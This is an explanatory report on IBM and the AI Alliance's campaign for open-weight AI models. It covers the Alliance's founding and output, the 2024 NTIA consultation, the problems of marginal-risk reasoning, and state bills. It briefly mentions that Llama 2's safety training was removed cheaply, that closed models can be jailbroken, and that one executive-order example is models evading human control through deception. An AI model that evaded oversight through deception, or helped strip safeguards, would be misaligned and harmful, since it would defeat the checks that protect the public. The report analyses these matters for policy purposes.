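# IBM and the AI Alliance on Open AI Models, Innovation and Safety

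## The AI Alliance: its founding, members and work

The AI Alliance is an international coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and public bodies that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. Its founders hold that AI improves faster and becomes safer when outsiders can download, examine and adapt models. IBM also holds that governments should regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and leave developers free to publish the models themselves. Opponents answer that people who want to do harm can also use a published model, and that nobody can take it back.

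### Weights, openness and why release is permanent

The dispute concerns foundation models, large AI models that learn from broad data and can then perform many tasks. Developers train a model by feeding it examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights, some fairly standard code and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

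The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, and everyone else sends requests to a service run by the developer or a partner, as with ChatGPT. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whatever else its developer discloses. "Open-source AI" is a stricter label with no settled meaning. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone may examine, modify and build on the code. In *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, O'Brien (2023) explained for the Associated Press that computer scientists disagree about which components of AI must be public and which restrictions on use are acceptable. Most strict definitions require a permissive licence, the code and information about the training data. Meta's Llama 2, a prominent open-weight model of 2023, did not meet these definitions because its licence required the very largest companies to ask Meta for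 permission and Meta did not publish the training data.

The comparison with software is also misleading because a programmer can read source code and find the line that causes a fault, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Researchers who have the weights can inspect the model's insides with experiments that a closed service doesn't allow, but this falls short of making the model transparent.

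Releasing a model's weights is permanent because files copy easily. The developer of a closed model can log requests, block an account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but none of these measures affects a copy on someone else's machine. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. O'Brien reported that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few weeks before the Alliance's launch, listed both "substantial benefits to innovation" from open weights and security risks such as "the removal of safeguards within the model". Permanence also benefits honest users. A hospital that builds on a downloaded model keeps it even if the supplier raises its prices or goes out of business.

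### The launch of December 2023

The AI Alliance's launch statement named a broad group of founding members, including the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Cerebras, large technology firms such as Dell, Oracle and Sony, and AI start-ups such as Stability AI and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. The coalition also had great scientific breadth, with universities such as Yale and Tokyo, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and the US National Science Foundation among its members. But it lacked most of the companies with the strongest models. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (2023) noted on the day of the launch that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, was also missing, while several of its competitors had signed up to a programme that included better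 software for a wider range of AI hardware.

Darío Gil, then IBM's director of research, made the public case that morning in Fortune. Gil (2023) wrote *The future of AI is too important to be decided behind closed doors* in response to OpenAI's sudden dismissal and rehiring of its chief executive, Sam Altman, a few weeks earlier. He saw the episode as an example of what happens when a technology that affects everyone depends on a handful of personalities and institutions. He argued that AI could either be controlled by a few companies with closed products, which would stifle innovation, hoard the benefits and leave oversight doubtful, or develop in a shared ecosystem of open software, models and tools, where a wide range of institutions would set the direction and build the guardrails together. He even claimed that governance and safety can improve only through such an open community.

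Gil's argument is weakest where it moves from the OpenAI affair to open models. That affair was about who governs a company. Publishing a model's weights changes who can use and study it, but the developer still decides what to train, on which data and for what purpose. Gil's article also doesn't address the worry that some of the many people with access to an open model will misuse it.

The launch statement did not require members to publish anything. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the members' shared tools would help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". The alliance had not finished setting up its governance. Gil told Fortune that the group had concentrated on building the coalition and agreeing on its objectives, and that working groups and perhaps an external non-profit would follow (Weiss, 2023). IBM was separately committing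 about $100 million over five years to AI research at universities.

### What each side said about the other's motives

Each camp attributed the other's position to business interests. Chris Padilla, the head of IBM's government affairs team, told O'Brien that warnings about open source were a "classic regulatory capture approach". He meant that companies with closed products stir up fear so that lawmakers will hold back their open competitors, a looser sense than the usual one of an agency coming to serve the firms it oversees. As a precedent, he cited Microsoft, which had for decades opposed open-source programs that could compete with Windows or Office. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" to the same end.

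This argument has some merit. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in April 2023 that there were obvious near-term commercial incentives against open source. But he also gave a longer-term reason, that a future system might be too powerful to publish safely, such as an AI that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory. Other critics had no product to protect, and regulatory capture is a poor explanation of their views. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, told O'Brien that existing models could already help people mount disinformation campaigns against elections. He compared AI to the physics behind the atomic bomb, where there were good reasons to think twice about sharing the details. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that had long criticised Meta, called it "completely irresponsible" to deploy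 such models to the public while no guardrails existed. In principle, better guardrails would meet her objection.

IBM and Meta had their own interests in open models. Neither sold the leading closed model, and both stood to gain if the basic technology became cheap and common. IBM had backed the open-source operating system Linux since the 1990s in its long competition with Microsoft. Such motives are a reason to check a company's claims about risk, but they do not show whether the risk is real. That depends on what people can do with the weights.

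David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had already directed the same suspicion at advocates of openness. Their paper *Open (For Business)*, posted in August 2023 and developed into a 2024 article in *Nature*, grants that open models let outsiders examine, reuse and extend them, but disputes that this spreads power. A few companies control the computing power, data and labour needed to build a large model, and outsiders who adapt an open model typically use those companies' tools. For example, much of the field writes its models in PyTorch, a software framework created by Meta, so outsiders' work in PyTorch fits easily into Meta's own systems. A company can thus benefit from other people's labour, and invoke openness when it lobbies for lighter rules, while the market stays as concentrated as before.

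This is a serious problem for Gil's picture of a highway that belongs to the many, but less of one for the narrower claim that releasing models is useful. A university laboratory that could never afford to train a large model gains freedom when it can download one, even if the same companies still lead the market. The Alliance has since conceded part of the argument. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, LeCun, who became its chief science adviser in April 2026, says of open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

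### What the Alliance promised and what it delivered

The AI Alliance set six objectives in its launch statement. A year later it published *Our First Year*, an account of its work that can be compared with those objectives.

| Objective at launch | Output by December 2024 |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety tools | A guide to safety tools, a draft taxonomy of evaluations, the Safety BAT leaderboard, version 0.1 of an evaluation software stack |
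| Open foundation models, including multilingual and scientific ones | SemiKong, a model for the semiconductor industry; projects in geospatial data, health, law and other fields |
| Software for a wider range of AI chips | A guide to existing software for GPUs and other accelerators |
| AI skills and academic research | A guide to AI competencies with the Aspen Institute; early work on an open research cloud |
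| Education of the public and policymakers, including on "precision regulation" | Submissions to US and Japanese agencies; a statement against California's AI safety bill SB 1047 |
| Initiatives and events for open development | About 30 events in ten countries; an initiative to collect training data with clear licences and origins |

By then the Alliance had more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries and counted 93 active projects. Many of those projects belonged to members, some of which had their own reasons to build them. The guide to safety tools, for instance, is useful as a catalogue of existing products, including Meta's Llama Guard and IBM's Granite Guardian.

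The safety tools matter most here because the Alliance claims that an open community makes AI safer. Its taxonomy of evaluations sorts well over a hundred existing tests by what they measure, so that developers can find a suitable one. The Alliance fairly calls it a "very rough and incomplete draft". It lists many tests of reading comprehension, reasoning and low-resource languages such as Basque, but has only one main heading about harm, which covers bias, fairness, toxic content and ethical reasoning. WMDP, a test of whether a model has knowledge useful for making biological, chemical or cyber weapons, appears under reading comprehension and is described as measuring "document processing". GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, appears as "general public question answering". The WMDP mistake is more awkward, since help with weapons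 is a central concern in the debate over open weights.

Safety BAT measures how closely AI benchmarks agree with one another. BAT stands for Benchmark Agreement Testing, and the tool runs on IBM's BenchBench program, according to the AI Alliance's *Safety BAT* page. It combines many benchmarks into one aggregate, measures how far each benchmark agrees with that aggregate, and expresses the result as a Z score, which gives a benchmark's distance from the average in standard deviations. According to the AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard* guide, a developer can use the ranking to find a cheaper or more private test with acceptable coverage, and someone creating a new benchmark can check it against established ones. The leaderboard does not rate the safety of any model, and benchmarks that all miss the same danger can still agree closely.

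There is little evidence that the AI Alliance's software is widely used. Its *safetybat* repository began as a copy of IBM's program and had five contributors, and as of August 2025 it had not changed in nine months. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, users can bookmark a project with a star. In mid-2026 Good First Issue's *The-AI-Alliance repositories* page showed 18 stars for the evaluation stack and 16 for the open data initiative, though developers were still working on both. The Alliance's more popular repositories, which are tools for building applications, had only dozens of stars. One that it was featuring in April 2026, a program for chatting with one's own website, had 78. Stars are a crude measure, since companies can use a tool without starring it. Still, popular AI software has tens of thousands of stars, and these counts seem low for the "industry-standard community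 hub" for evaluation that the Alliance promised for 2025.

MLCommons, a non-profit member of the Alliance, runs the AILuminate family of safety benchmarks and reports 59,624 test prompts and 109 models tested. MLCommons predates the Alliance, so it is hard to credit the Alliance with this large-scale safety work. The Alliance's own evaluation work has moved towards software quality. Its *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* now concentrate on teaching developers to write tests for the AI features in their applications.

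Project Tapestry, which the Alliance launched in April 2026, is much more ambitious and comes close to answering Widder, West and Whittaker. It is meant to let institutions in different countries train one open foundation model together. Each site trains a copy on its own data, and the sites exchange and merge their weights at intervals without sharing the data itself. Every partner may then build its own version on the shared base. On 1 September 2026 the Alliance published first results from four sites across India, Australia and the United States, and openly reported problems. Halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse, even with the same total amount of training. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data early and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. The teams also tried further training on culturally specific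 texts, which changed a model's answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use.

The Alliance plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model from the summer of 2027, if it can find the computing power, data and money. It wants the eventual system to outperform all others and plans to let every partner own a version. Its three workstreams for the autumn of 2026 cover joint training, cultural alignment and data governance. None covers testing for misuse, which is a notable gap given those aims.

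### Legal form, leadership and Meta's retreat

The Alliance took eighteen months to settle the governance that Gil had left open. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits, a research and education organisation under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code and a trade association for advocacy and industry standards under section 501(c)(6). The first is free to join, though members should contribute time or other resources, while the second charges dues. By 2026 the Alliance had more than 200 members.

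The trade association is open about its purpose. In mid-2026, the AI Alliance told prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded" and warned that regulation could block open models. Dues fund publicity campaigns and efforts to teach Congress and federal agencies about open source, and members who pay for the top tier get a seat on the policy steering committee. These practices are normal for a trade body, but they mean that Padilla's complaint about companies that lobby for convenient rules now applies to both sides.

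Meta's role has shrunk. Under the 2025 plan, a Meta representative would chair both boards jointly with Anthony Annunziata of IBM. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still listed Meta's seats as "To be announced". By August the AI Alliance had removed those seats, and Annunziata was sole chairman of the research body. By 29 November 2026 Annunziata was also gone from the page. The AI Alliance then listed Christopher Nguyen of the start-up Aitomatic, directors from MLCommons, Common Crawl and BrightQuery, and LeCun, who had left Meta to co-found a company. It named no one for the board of the trade association. Neither founding company had a visible seat on either board, though the page may have been out of date and Meta was still on the association's list of members in July.

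Meta has also moved away from open release. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, along with the weights of the company's largest model yet. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns. In April 2026 the company launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed model, and said only that it hoped to open later versions. Commercial reasons probably played a part, but Zuckerberg's stated reason for caution is close to the one Sutskever gave in 2023, when Meta's chief AI scientist was dismissing such worries as fearmongering.

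## The 2024 comments to the US government on open model weights

In February 2024 the US government asked the public whether it should restrict the release of powerful open-weight models. IBM and the AI Alliance both replied. IBM had published its position earlier, on the day the Alliance launched.

### IBM's case before the review

IBM published the policy paper *Why We Must Protect an Open Innovation Ecosystem for AI* on 5 December 2023. Its author, Joshua New, a senior fellow at the company's Policy Lab, made two recommendations, which Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes. New wanted governments to regulate applications of AI in the same way whether the underlying model is open or closed. He opposed rules on the technology itself, particularly a licensing regime that would require developers to get government permission to build or release a model. He argued that such rules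 would hold back open innovation and competition, and even safety and security. He also asked governments to give open ecosystems practical help. For example, he wanted the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States to encourage openly licensed standards and prioritise open access to safety research.

Behind the first recommendation is "precision regulation", which IBM has promoted since January 2020, when it appeared in Hagemann and Leclerc's *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (2020). Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc ran the Policy Lab. In the version of their paper that IBM (2023) posted, a company starts by estimating how much harm an AI system could do, given its intended use, its degree of automation and how heavily people rely on it. The company's duties then grow with the risk. It should

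- make a senior official responsible for AI ethics,
- assess high-risk uses in detail and keep records that others can audit,
- tell people when it is using AI,
- be able to explain decisions that matter to them, and
- test for bias and security before and after deployment.

A system that decides on loans would need a full appraisal, and a film recommender only a quick one. Hagemann and Leclerc divided responsibility between firms that supply research and tools and firms that train or run the final system, based on which can better prevent harm. They preferred agreed standards to new AI-specific requirements, with some protection from liability for companies that follow the standards.

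This is a sensible way to govern a bank or a hospital, which is identifiable and wants to obey the law, but it suits the misuse of open models much less well. Someone writing malware won't appoint an ethics official, and the developer's intended use is a poor guide to what a stranger will do with a downloaded model. The principle that responsibility should follow control even counts against New's position, because the developer of an open-weight model has control only until release, which would be the natural point for a check. IBM could answer that the law already punishes the attack, and that governments can police other steps, such as the purchase of laboratory supplies. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model helps the attacker.

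IBM has also compared AI with semiconductors. In a text carried by IT-Online, the company pointed out that nobody has ever licensed the invention of a new chip, and that governments instead regulate when, where and how people use chips. This precedent helps IBM less than it seems to, because the United States also uses export controls to decide who may buy the most advanced chips, before anyone has used them. Those controls depend on a seller handing a physical chip to a buyer, and publishing weights involves no such handover.

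### The question President Biden's order asked

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and to recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, took comments until 27 March 2024. It received 332 comments and published its conclusions in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

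The order defines dual-use foundation models narrowly. Such a model is trained on broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (in practice, its weights). It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards, which is reasonable because they can be cheap to remove. NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, without harming its performance.

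Size is a poor proxy for danger, as NTIA acknowledged. It treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its remit, but noted that many capable open models were smaller and that small models keep catching up with older large ones. The limit also left out some of the best-documented harm. People were already using open image generators to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, and the largest version of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of these generators, then had about 3 billion parameters.

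### What IBM and the Alliance told NTIA

IBM asked the government to preserve and prioritise the benefits of open innovation, according to the summary in the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. IBM listed these as greater safety, national competitiveness, and wider access to a more transparent technology. NTIA quotes two passages that explain the reasoning on competition and safety.

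On competition, IBM argued that open ecosystems let small firms, large firms and research institutions develop new products without "steep, and potentially prohibitive, upfront costs". NTIA agreed only in part. In a note on how far the benefits depend on other resources, it quoted both IBM and a warning by Widder, West and Whittaker about the cost of computing power. The agency expected open weights to make the market for AI applications more competitive, but to have little effect on the market for the most advanced models. To illustrate the problem, it pointed out that a proposed national research resource for AI would cost $2.6 billion over six years, while Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone.

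On safety, IBM argued that outsiders need "deep access" to a model, including its weights, to find vulnerabilities and undesirable behaviour. Without it, IBM said, their evaluations "will be severely limited in their effectiveness". EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave NTIA good evidence for this from a study of how language models memorise their training data. The researchers, some of them at Google, had written that they could not have done the work without EleutherAI's public release of its data and models.

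But IBM's argument shows only that evaluators need the weights, not that everybody should have them. Anthony Barrett, another commenter, told NTIA that protected access for independent researchers could bring the same benefits. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, likewise recommended "structured access", in which a developer lets people use a model under controlled conditions. The best response to them is a practical one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which observed that many academic developers of biological models lack the time, money and infrastructure to run a controlled service. A developer might also get to choose its own examiners, and a company with something to hide would choose lenient ones. These are real drawbacks of restricting access, though they seem manageable for the few rich companies that build the largest models.

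The Alliance sent its own comment, announced in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, the Alliance wanted independent research on reliable ways to assess the marginal risk of open models, and wanted that research to shape regulation. It also asked for effective risk management frameworks for developers, and for regulators to weigh the benefits of openness for economic growth and access. New had rejected regulation of the technology in principle, but the Alliance seemed willing to accept some if the evidence supported it. Its position therefore depends heavily on what counts as marginal risk.

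### Marginal risk and its problems

Researchers from Stanford and Princeton gave the standard definition in their own comment, Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the extent to which open models increase risk relative to closed models or to existing technologies such as search engines. As a sum:

marginal risk = risk after the weights are released − risk from closed models and existing technology

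NTIA adopted the idea and cited 17 supporting comments, from organisations as different as Meta and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In its version, a risk from open weights counts only if it exceeds the risk from closed weights, from search engines or smaller models, and from open models already in circulation.

If a library book explains how to make a poison, a model that gives the same explanation adds little danger, and restricting the model would sacrifice a lot for almost no gain in safety. In July 2024 NTIA judged that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than the internet did. It added that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It called the marginal risk for cyberattacks unclear. Much stronger models have appeared since NTIA made these judgements.

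One awkward consequence is that one company's poor security makes another company's open release look safer. Users can often "jailbreak" a closed model, or trick it into answering requests it should refuse, and the easier this is, the less risk an open model appears to add. NTIA anticipated this problem and warned that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

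A more serious difficulty is that small additions accumulate. Suppose that 100 serious cyberattacks would occur each year without any open-weight models, and that a regulator allows any release that would add no more than five. Ten developers then each release a model that adds four attacks.

| Release | Attacks per year before | Added by this release | Attacks per year after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
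| 1st | 100 | 4 | 104 | Allow |
| 2nd | 104 | 4 | 108 | Allow |
| 10th | 136 | 4 | 140 | Allow |

Every release passes, and the number of attacks rises by 40%. The regulator would have blocked a single model that added 40 attacks.

Defenders of the marginal approach can reasonably reply that when the tenth developer applies, the other nine models are already on people's computers, so a refusal can prevent only four attacks. NTIA gave essentially this reason for including released models in the baseline. The reply is correct about a single decision, but a government usually chooses a rule that will cover all ten releases, and that rule could affect as many as 40 attacks. The number would probably be smaller, because closed models and foreign developers would supply some of the same help anyway. A fair count would also include the accumulated benefits of all ten releases.

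It would be better to judge individual releases by their marginal risk and also limit the total risk. NTIA came close to this when it proposed that officials track indicators of risk and compare them with specified thresholds. That would catch a gradual rise in risk if the thresholds apply to the overall level of harm and officials do not raise them after each release.

Timing is the hardest problem with requiring evidence before regulation, as the Alliance wanted to do. Most research is on models that developers have already released, so NTIA conceded that evidence for restricting a dangerous model might arrive only after its release, when it would be too late to recall it.

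Open models tend to reach the same abilities as closed models some time later, so a government that tests the best closed models gets some advance warning. Commenters gave NTIA very different estimates of the delay. The Center for AI Policy put it at about 18 months, and the medical AI company Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Stability AI, which develops open models, argued that the delay was shrinking. It said an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. If Stability AI was right, a government would have less warning and would need to decide in advance what to do when a closed model crosses a threshold.

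### The case for holding some weights back

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, gave NTIA nearly the opposite advice from IBM. It wanted developers of high-risk models to withhold the weights from wide release. Both organisations thought rules should become stricter as risk rises, but IBM judged risk by how a model is used and the Center by what the model can do. IBM's approach works better when the same model is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, as with a chatbot that drafts poems and also screens job applicants. The Center's approach is more convincing for a model that could give any user substantial help with a biological weapon, since one bad user among millions could be enough to cause serious harm.

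Other commenters supplied evidence for this side. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were abusing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. OpenAI sells closed models and had an interest in the argument, but developers do lose this oversight when they release model weights.

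The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which had no such product to defend, described Evo, an open model of DNA with 7 billion parameters. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center used this example to argue that a developer's decision to leave a dangerous ability out of an open model is "far from final", though it did not claim that this further training was dangerous in itself.

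NTIA also set out strong arguments that restrictions could slow research on safety and bias, and drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries kept publishing comparable weights, the United States would suffer these harms without removing the danger. Some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects publishing weights as speech. According to the Open Source Initiative, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, compared the issue with past disputes over encryption, another technology with both civilian and military uses, and predicted that controls would fail and harm American competitiveness.

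The Johns Hopkins researchers took a middle position. They did not want export controls on open models in 2024, but they thought the biological risks were grave enough that the government should prepare such controls. This seems the most reasonable of the positions NTIA received, given how little anyone could prove about future models and how hard it would be to undo a mistake.

### NTIA's conclusion

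NTIA considered three policies: restricting the weights of dual-use foundation models, monitoring the field and building the capacity to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose the second and concluded that the government should not restrict the wide availability of these weights "at this time". It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that officials collect and evaluate evidence and act on it if the risks grew. Those actions could include restricting access to models.

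This was a good result for IBM, but it was not what New had asked for. He objected on principle to regulating the technology, while NTIA declined to restrict weights only because it lacked evidence. The agency also suggested that the government might, if appropriate, require audits and disclosures from developers of dual-use models, open or closed. These rules would apply regardless of how the models were used. NTIA also decided against simply promoting openness, partly because that would make it harder for the government to understand and prepare for new risks.

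The recommendation also relied on the government to monitor the risks from foundation models and respond to them, but NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet do so effectively for many of those risks. Allowing developers to publish model weights is a cautious policy if monitoring is good, but without monitoring it differs little from the hands-off approach that the agency had rejected.

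The AI Alliance welcomed NTIA's conclusion in a statement that quoted it, including the words "at this time" and the call for monitoring. The quotation stops just before the sentence in which NTIA leaves open the option of restricting certain classes of weights later. The Alliance acknowledged the need to mitigate risks, but someone who read only its statement would probably think NTIA was more supportive of open release than it was. The Alliance later urged NIST, the US standards agency, to adopt the same marginal-risk standard, and IBM quoted NTIA's report in its own 2025 filing.

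The words "at this time" left the question open. After a security breach revived the debate, dozens of technology companies signed an open letter on 24 July 2026 against premature restrictions on open models, as Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics recounts in *Openness as Antidote*.

### Did the comments change anything?

NTIA cited IBM's comment four times. Besides the passages on competition and evaluation, it cited IBM on two points about monitoring: agencies with the relevant expertise may need to work together on specific risks, and other countries would need to cooperate. The Alliance's comment does not appear in notes 13 to 286, which contain nearly all of the report's citations of comments.

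These citations show that NTIA's staff read IBM's comment and found parts of it useful, but they are weak evidence of influence. Although NTIA said it had based its findings largely on public feedback, IBM's main requests were common ones. GitHub, EleutherAI and the software industry's trade association BSA also argued against restricting open weights. Databricks, a data and AI company, wanted regulators to concentrate on risky deployments, which is close to precision regulation. NTIA's definition of marginal risk closely resembles the one from Stanford and Princeton, and IBM is not among the 17 commenters NTIA cited in support of the concept. Showing that IBM changed the outcome would require a draft from before the consultation or an account from the officials involved.

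## Policy filings after the NTIA report

NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models, but it did not settle what developers should do before releasing one. NIST took up that question in the summer of 2024 with AI 800-1, its draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. The guidance was voluntary, but the Alliance thought several of its recommendations were impossible for developers of open models to follow.

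### What a developer can prevent

NIST's draft concentrated on the company that first trains a model. The AI Alliance objected that many others also affect the risks. A firm that builds an application chooses a model, adds its own data, adapts the model, tests it and monitors it in use, and it can create or reduce risk at each step. The original developer can't foresee every use, and the Alliance noted that a tool summarising a restaurant's lunch options carries a different risk from one summarising threats from a terrorist organisation. The Alliance argued that NIST should either cover everyone involved or keep to the risks that developers are uniquely placed to reduce.

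The Alliance makes a good point about accidents, but NIST was writing about misuse. Someone who downloads a model to attack a hospital's network is also the one deploying it, and doesn't want to reduce the risk. In that case, the developer's choices before release matter much more than the Alliance's example suggests.

The Alliance also complained that NIST expected developers to use methods that did not exist. The draft listed seven unsolved challenges in managing these risks, but its recommendations assumed they had been solved. NIST asked developers to measure threats, for instance, without explaining how to prioritise them. Other recommendations could not work for open models, such as being able to withdraw access or monitor use after release. The Alliance wanted NIST to call for research instead. It's reasonable not to demand tests that don't exist, but the Alliance didn't address the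 fact that the lack of tests is also a reason to be careful about releases that can't be reversed.

The Alliance did accept that developers of open models have some duties. It said they should identify the most significant misuse risks, and try to provoke misuse and train the model against it before release. After release, they should collect reports of harmful output and invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The measures after release are weaker for open models, because a fix reaches only the people who choose to download the new version. The Alliance also wanted NIST to limit its advice on theft to proprietary models. But a developer that plans to release an open model may test it and decide that it is too dangerous to publish, so the developer needs to keep the weights secure from the start.

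NIST's second draft, in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk and on open models, as the Alliance and others had asked.

### State bills

California's legislature was meanwhile debating SB 1047, a bill that set binding rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. According to a mid-2024 Assembly committee analysis, developers could not release such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

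The AI Alliance raised concerns about California's Senate Bill 1047 in May 2024 and later publicly supported a veto. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them rely more on proprietary ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). IBM's own position is less clear. The Assembly's analysis does not list IBM or the Alliance among the registered opponents, but it predates the final vote. IBM's trade association, BSA, was registered as opposed unless the bill was amended.

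The Alliance's statement did not name the provisions it objected to. Many open-source developers had feared a "kill switch" rule that would make them responsible for shutting down copies they no longer controlled. The mid-2024 amendments excluded those copies, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists the rule's scope among the points opponents had misrepresented. A better objection was that the ban on risky releases also covered modified versions of a model, up to a limit on the computing power used to modify it, so a developer had to judge what strangers could turn its model into. That is a heavy burden, though it is hard to see how anyone could assess the release of open weights without making that judgment.

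After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly (2025). The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* asked the group to explain why new laws were needed when existing ones could cover many uses of AI, and to present open-source development in its report as a way to address wider social concerns. The working group had asked where scientists were struggling to reach consensus, but the Alliance didn't answer that question. It replied with five specialised open models that are good examples of useful openness, including one for semiconductors and a family for Earth science built by IBM and NASA.

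In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) objected more sharply to New York's RAISE Act. The Alliance told the state's legislative leaders that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models, because it would hold developers responsible for harm they could not prevent. It also criticized using computing power to decide which models the law covered, since smaller and more efficient models were catching up with the largest. That criticism is fair, but a high threshold also exempts the start-ups that the Alliance wanted to protect. The Alliance argued that start-ups would still suffer if large developers stopped publishing models for them to build on.

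### What IBM and the Alliance asked of the Trump administration

The new administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan in early 2025. IBM's reply, *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), is dated 28 February, and the AI Alliance (2025) filed its own on 14 March. IBM kept its central principle that governments should regulate uses of AI according to risk, whether the model is open or closed, but several of the requests built around it were new.

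| Subject | IBM | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | On hardware, not on model weights or software | None on open models |
| State AI laws | A federal law should override them | No request |
| Outside audits | Not mandatory; companies assess themselves voluntarily | No request |
| Public computing power | Fund the National AI Research Resource | Make the same resource permanent |
| Government purchasing | Prefer commercially hosted shared platforms | Prioritise open models where feasible |

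IBM's position on assessment had softened by 2025. In 2020 Hagemann and Leclerc had wanted detailed assessments of high-risk uses, with auditable records. In 2025 IBM suggested "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)", although the companies that most need assessment are the least likely to volunteer for it. IBM made a better argument about state bills, which used different definitions and imposed conflicting duties. A single federal law would solve that problem, but how much protection people kept would depend on its contents, and IBM wanted "light touch requirements".

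IBM also conceded, unlike New in 2023, that new rules for the risks of foundation models "may be warranted at some point". But it thought an imprecise approach was still too dangerous to try.

The Alliance relied more on economics. It cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual US productivity growth, and a McKinsey estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion in global economic value. These figures are for generative AI as a whole, so they don't show how much of the gain depends on open models, which was the point at issue. The Alliance's claim that free models pressure closed developers to cut prices is more relevant and quite plausible.

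### How IBM quoted NTIA

IBM told the administration that NTIA had affirmed "the value and safety of open AI technologies". It quoted NTIA's conclusion as "government should not restrict the availability of open model weights", but NTIA's sentence was about "the wide availability of model weights" for dual-use models and ended with "at this time". The AI Alliance had quoted that sentence correctly in its comment to NIST.

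IBM's version rewords NTIA's provisional judgement as a general rule. It also leaves out NTIA's next sentence, which calls for active monitoring and the capacity to respond quickly. NTIA had found the evidence inconclusive and did not affirm that open models are safe.

In the same passage, IBM said that any conclusion about how best to manage the risks of open weights was premature because robust evidence of those risks was lacking. If so, it was also premature to conclude that export controls should not cover weights.

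### Self-destructing models

IBM gave one technical example of how openness improves safety. It said that a technique called self-destructing models makes dual-use models harder to exploit, and that researchers could develop it only because they had the open weights of "cutting-edge models".

The technique is an attempt to make a model hard to adapt for a harmful purpose even when an attacker has the weights. A foundation model normally gives anyone who adapts it a head start, which Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, define roughly as follows:

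head start = performance after adapting the trained model − performance after adapting an untrained model with the same data

The head start on a harmful task should be zero or less, so that an attacker would do at least as well starting from scratch. To achieve this, the researchers repeatedly simulate an attacker who trains a copy of the model for the harmful task. After each attack, they adjust the original weights so that the attacker would do worse, while keeping the model good at a task they want to preserve.

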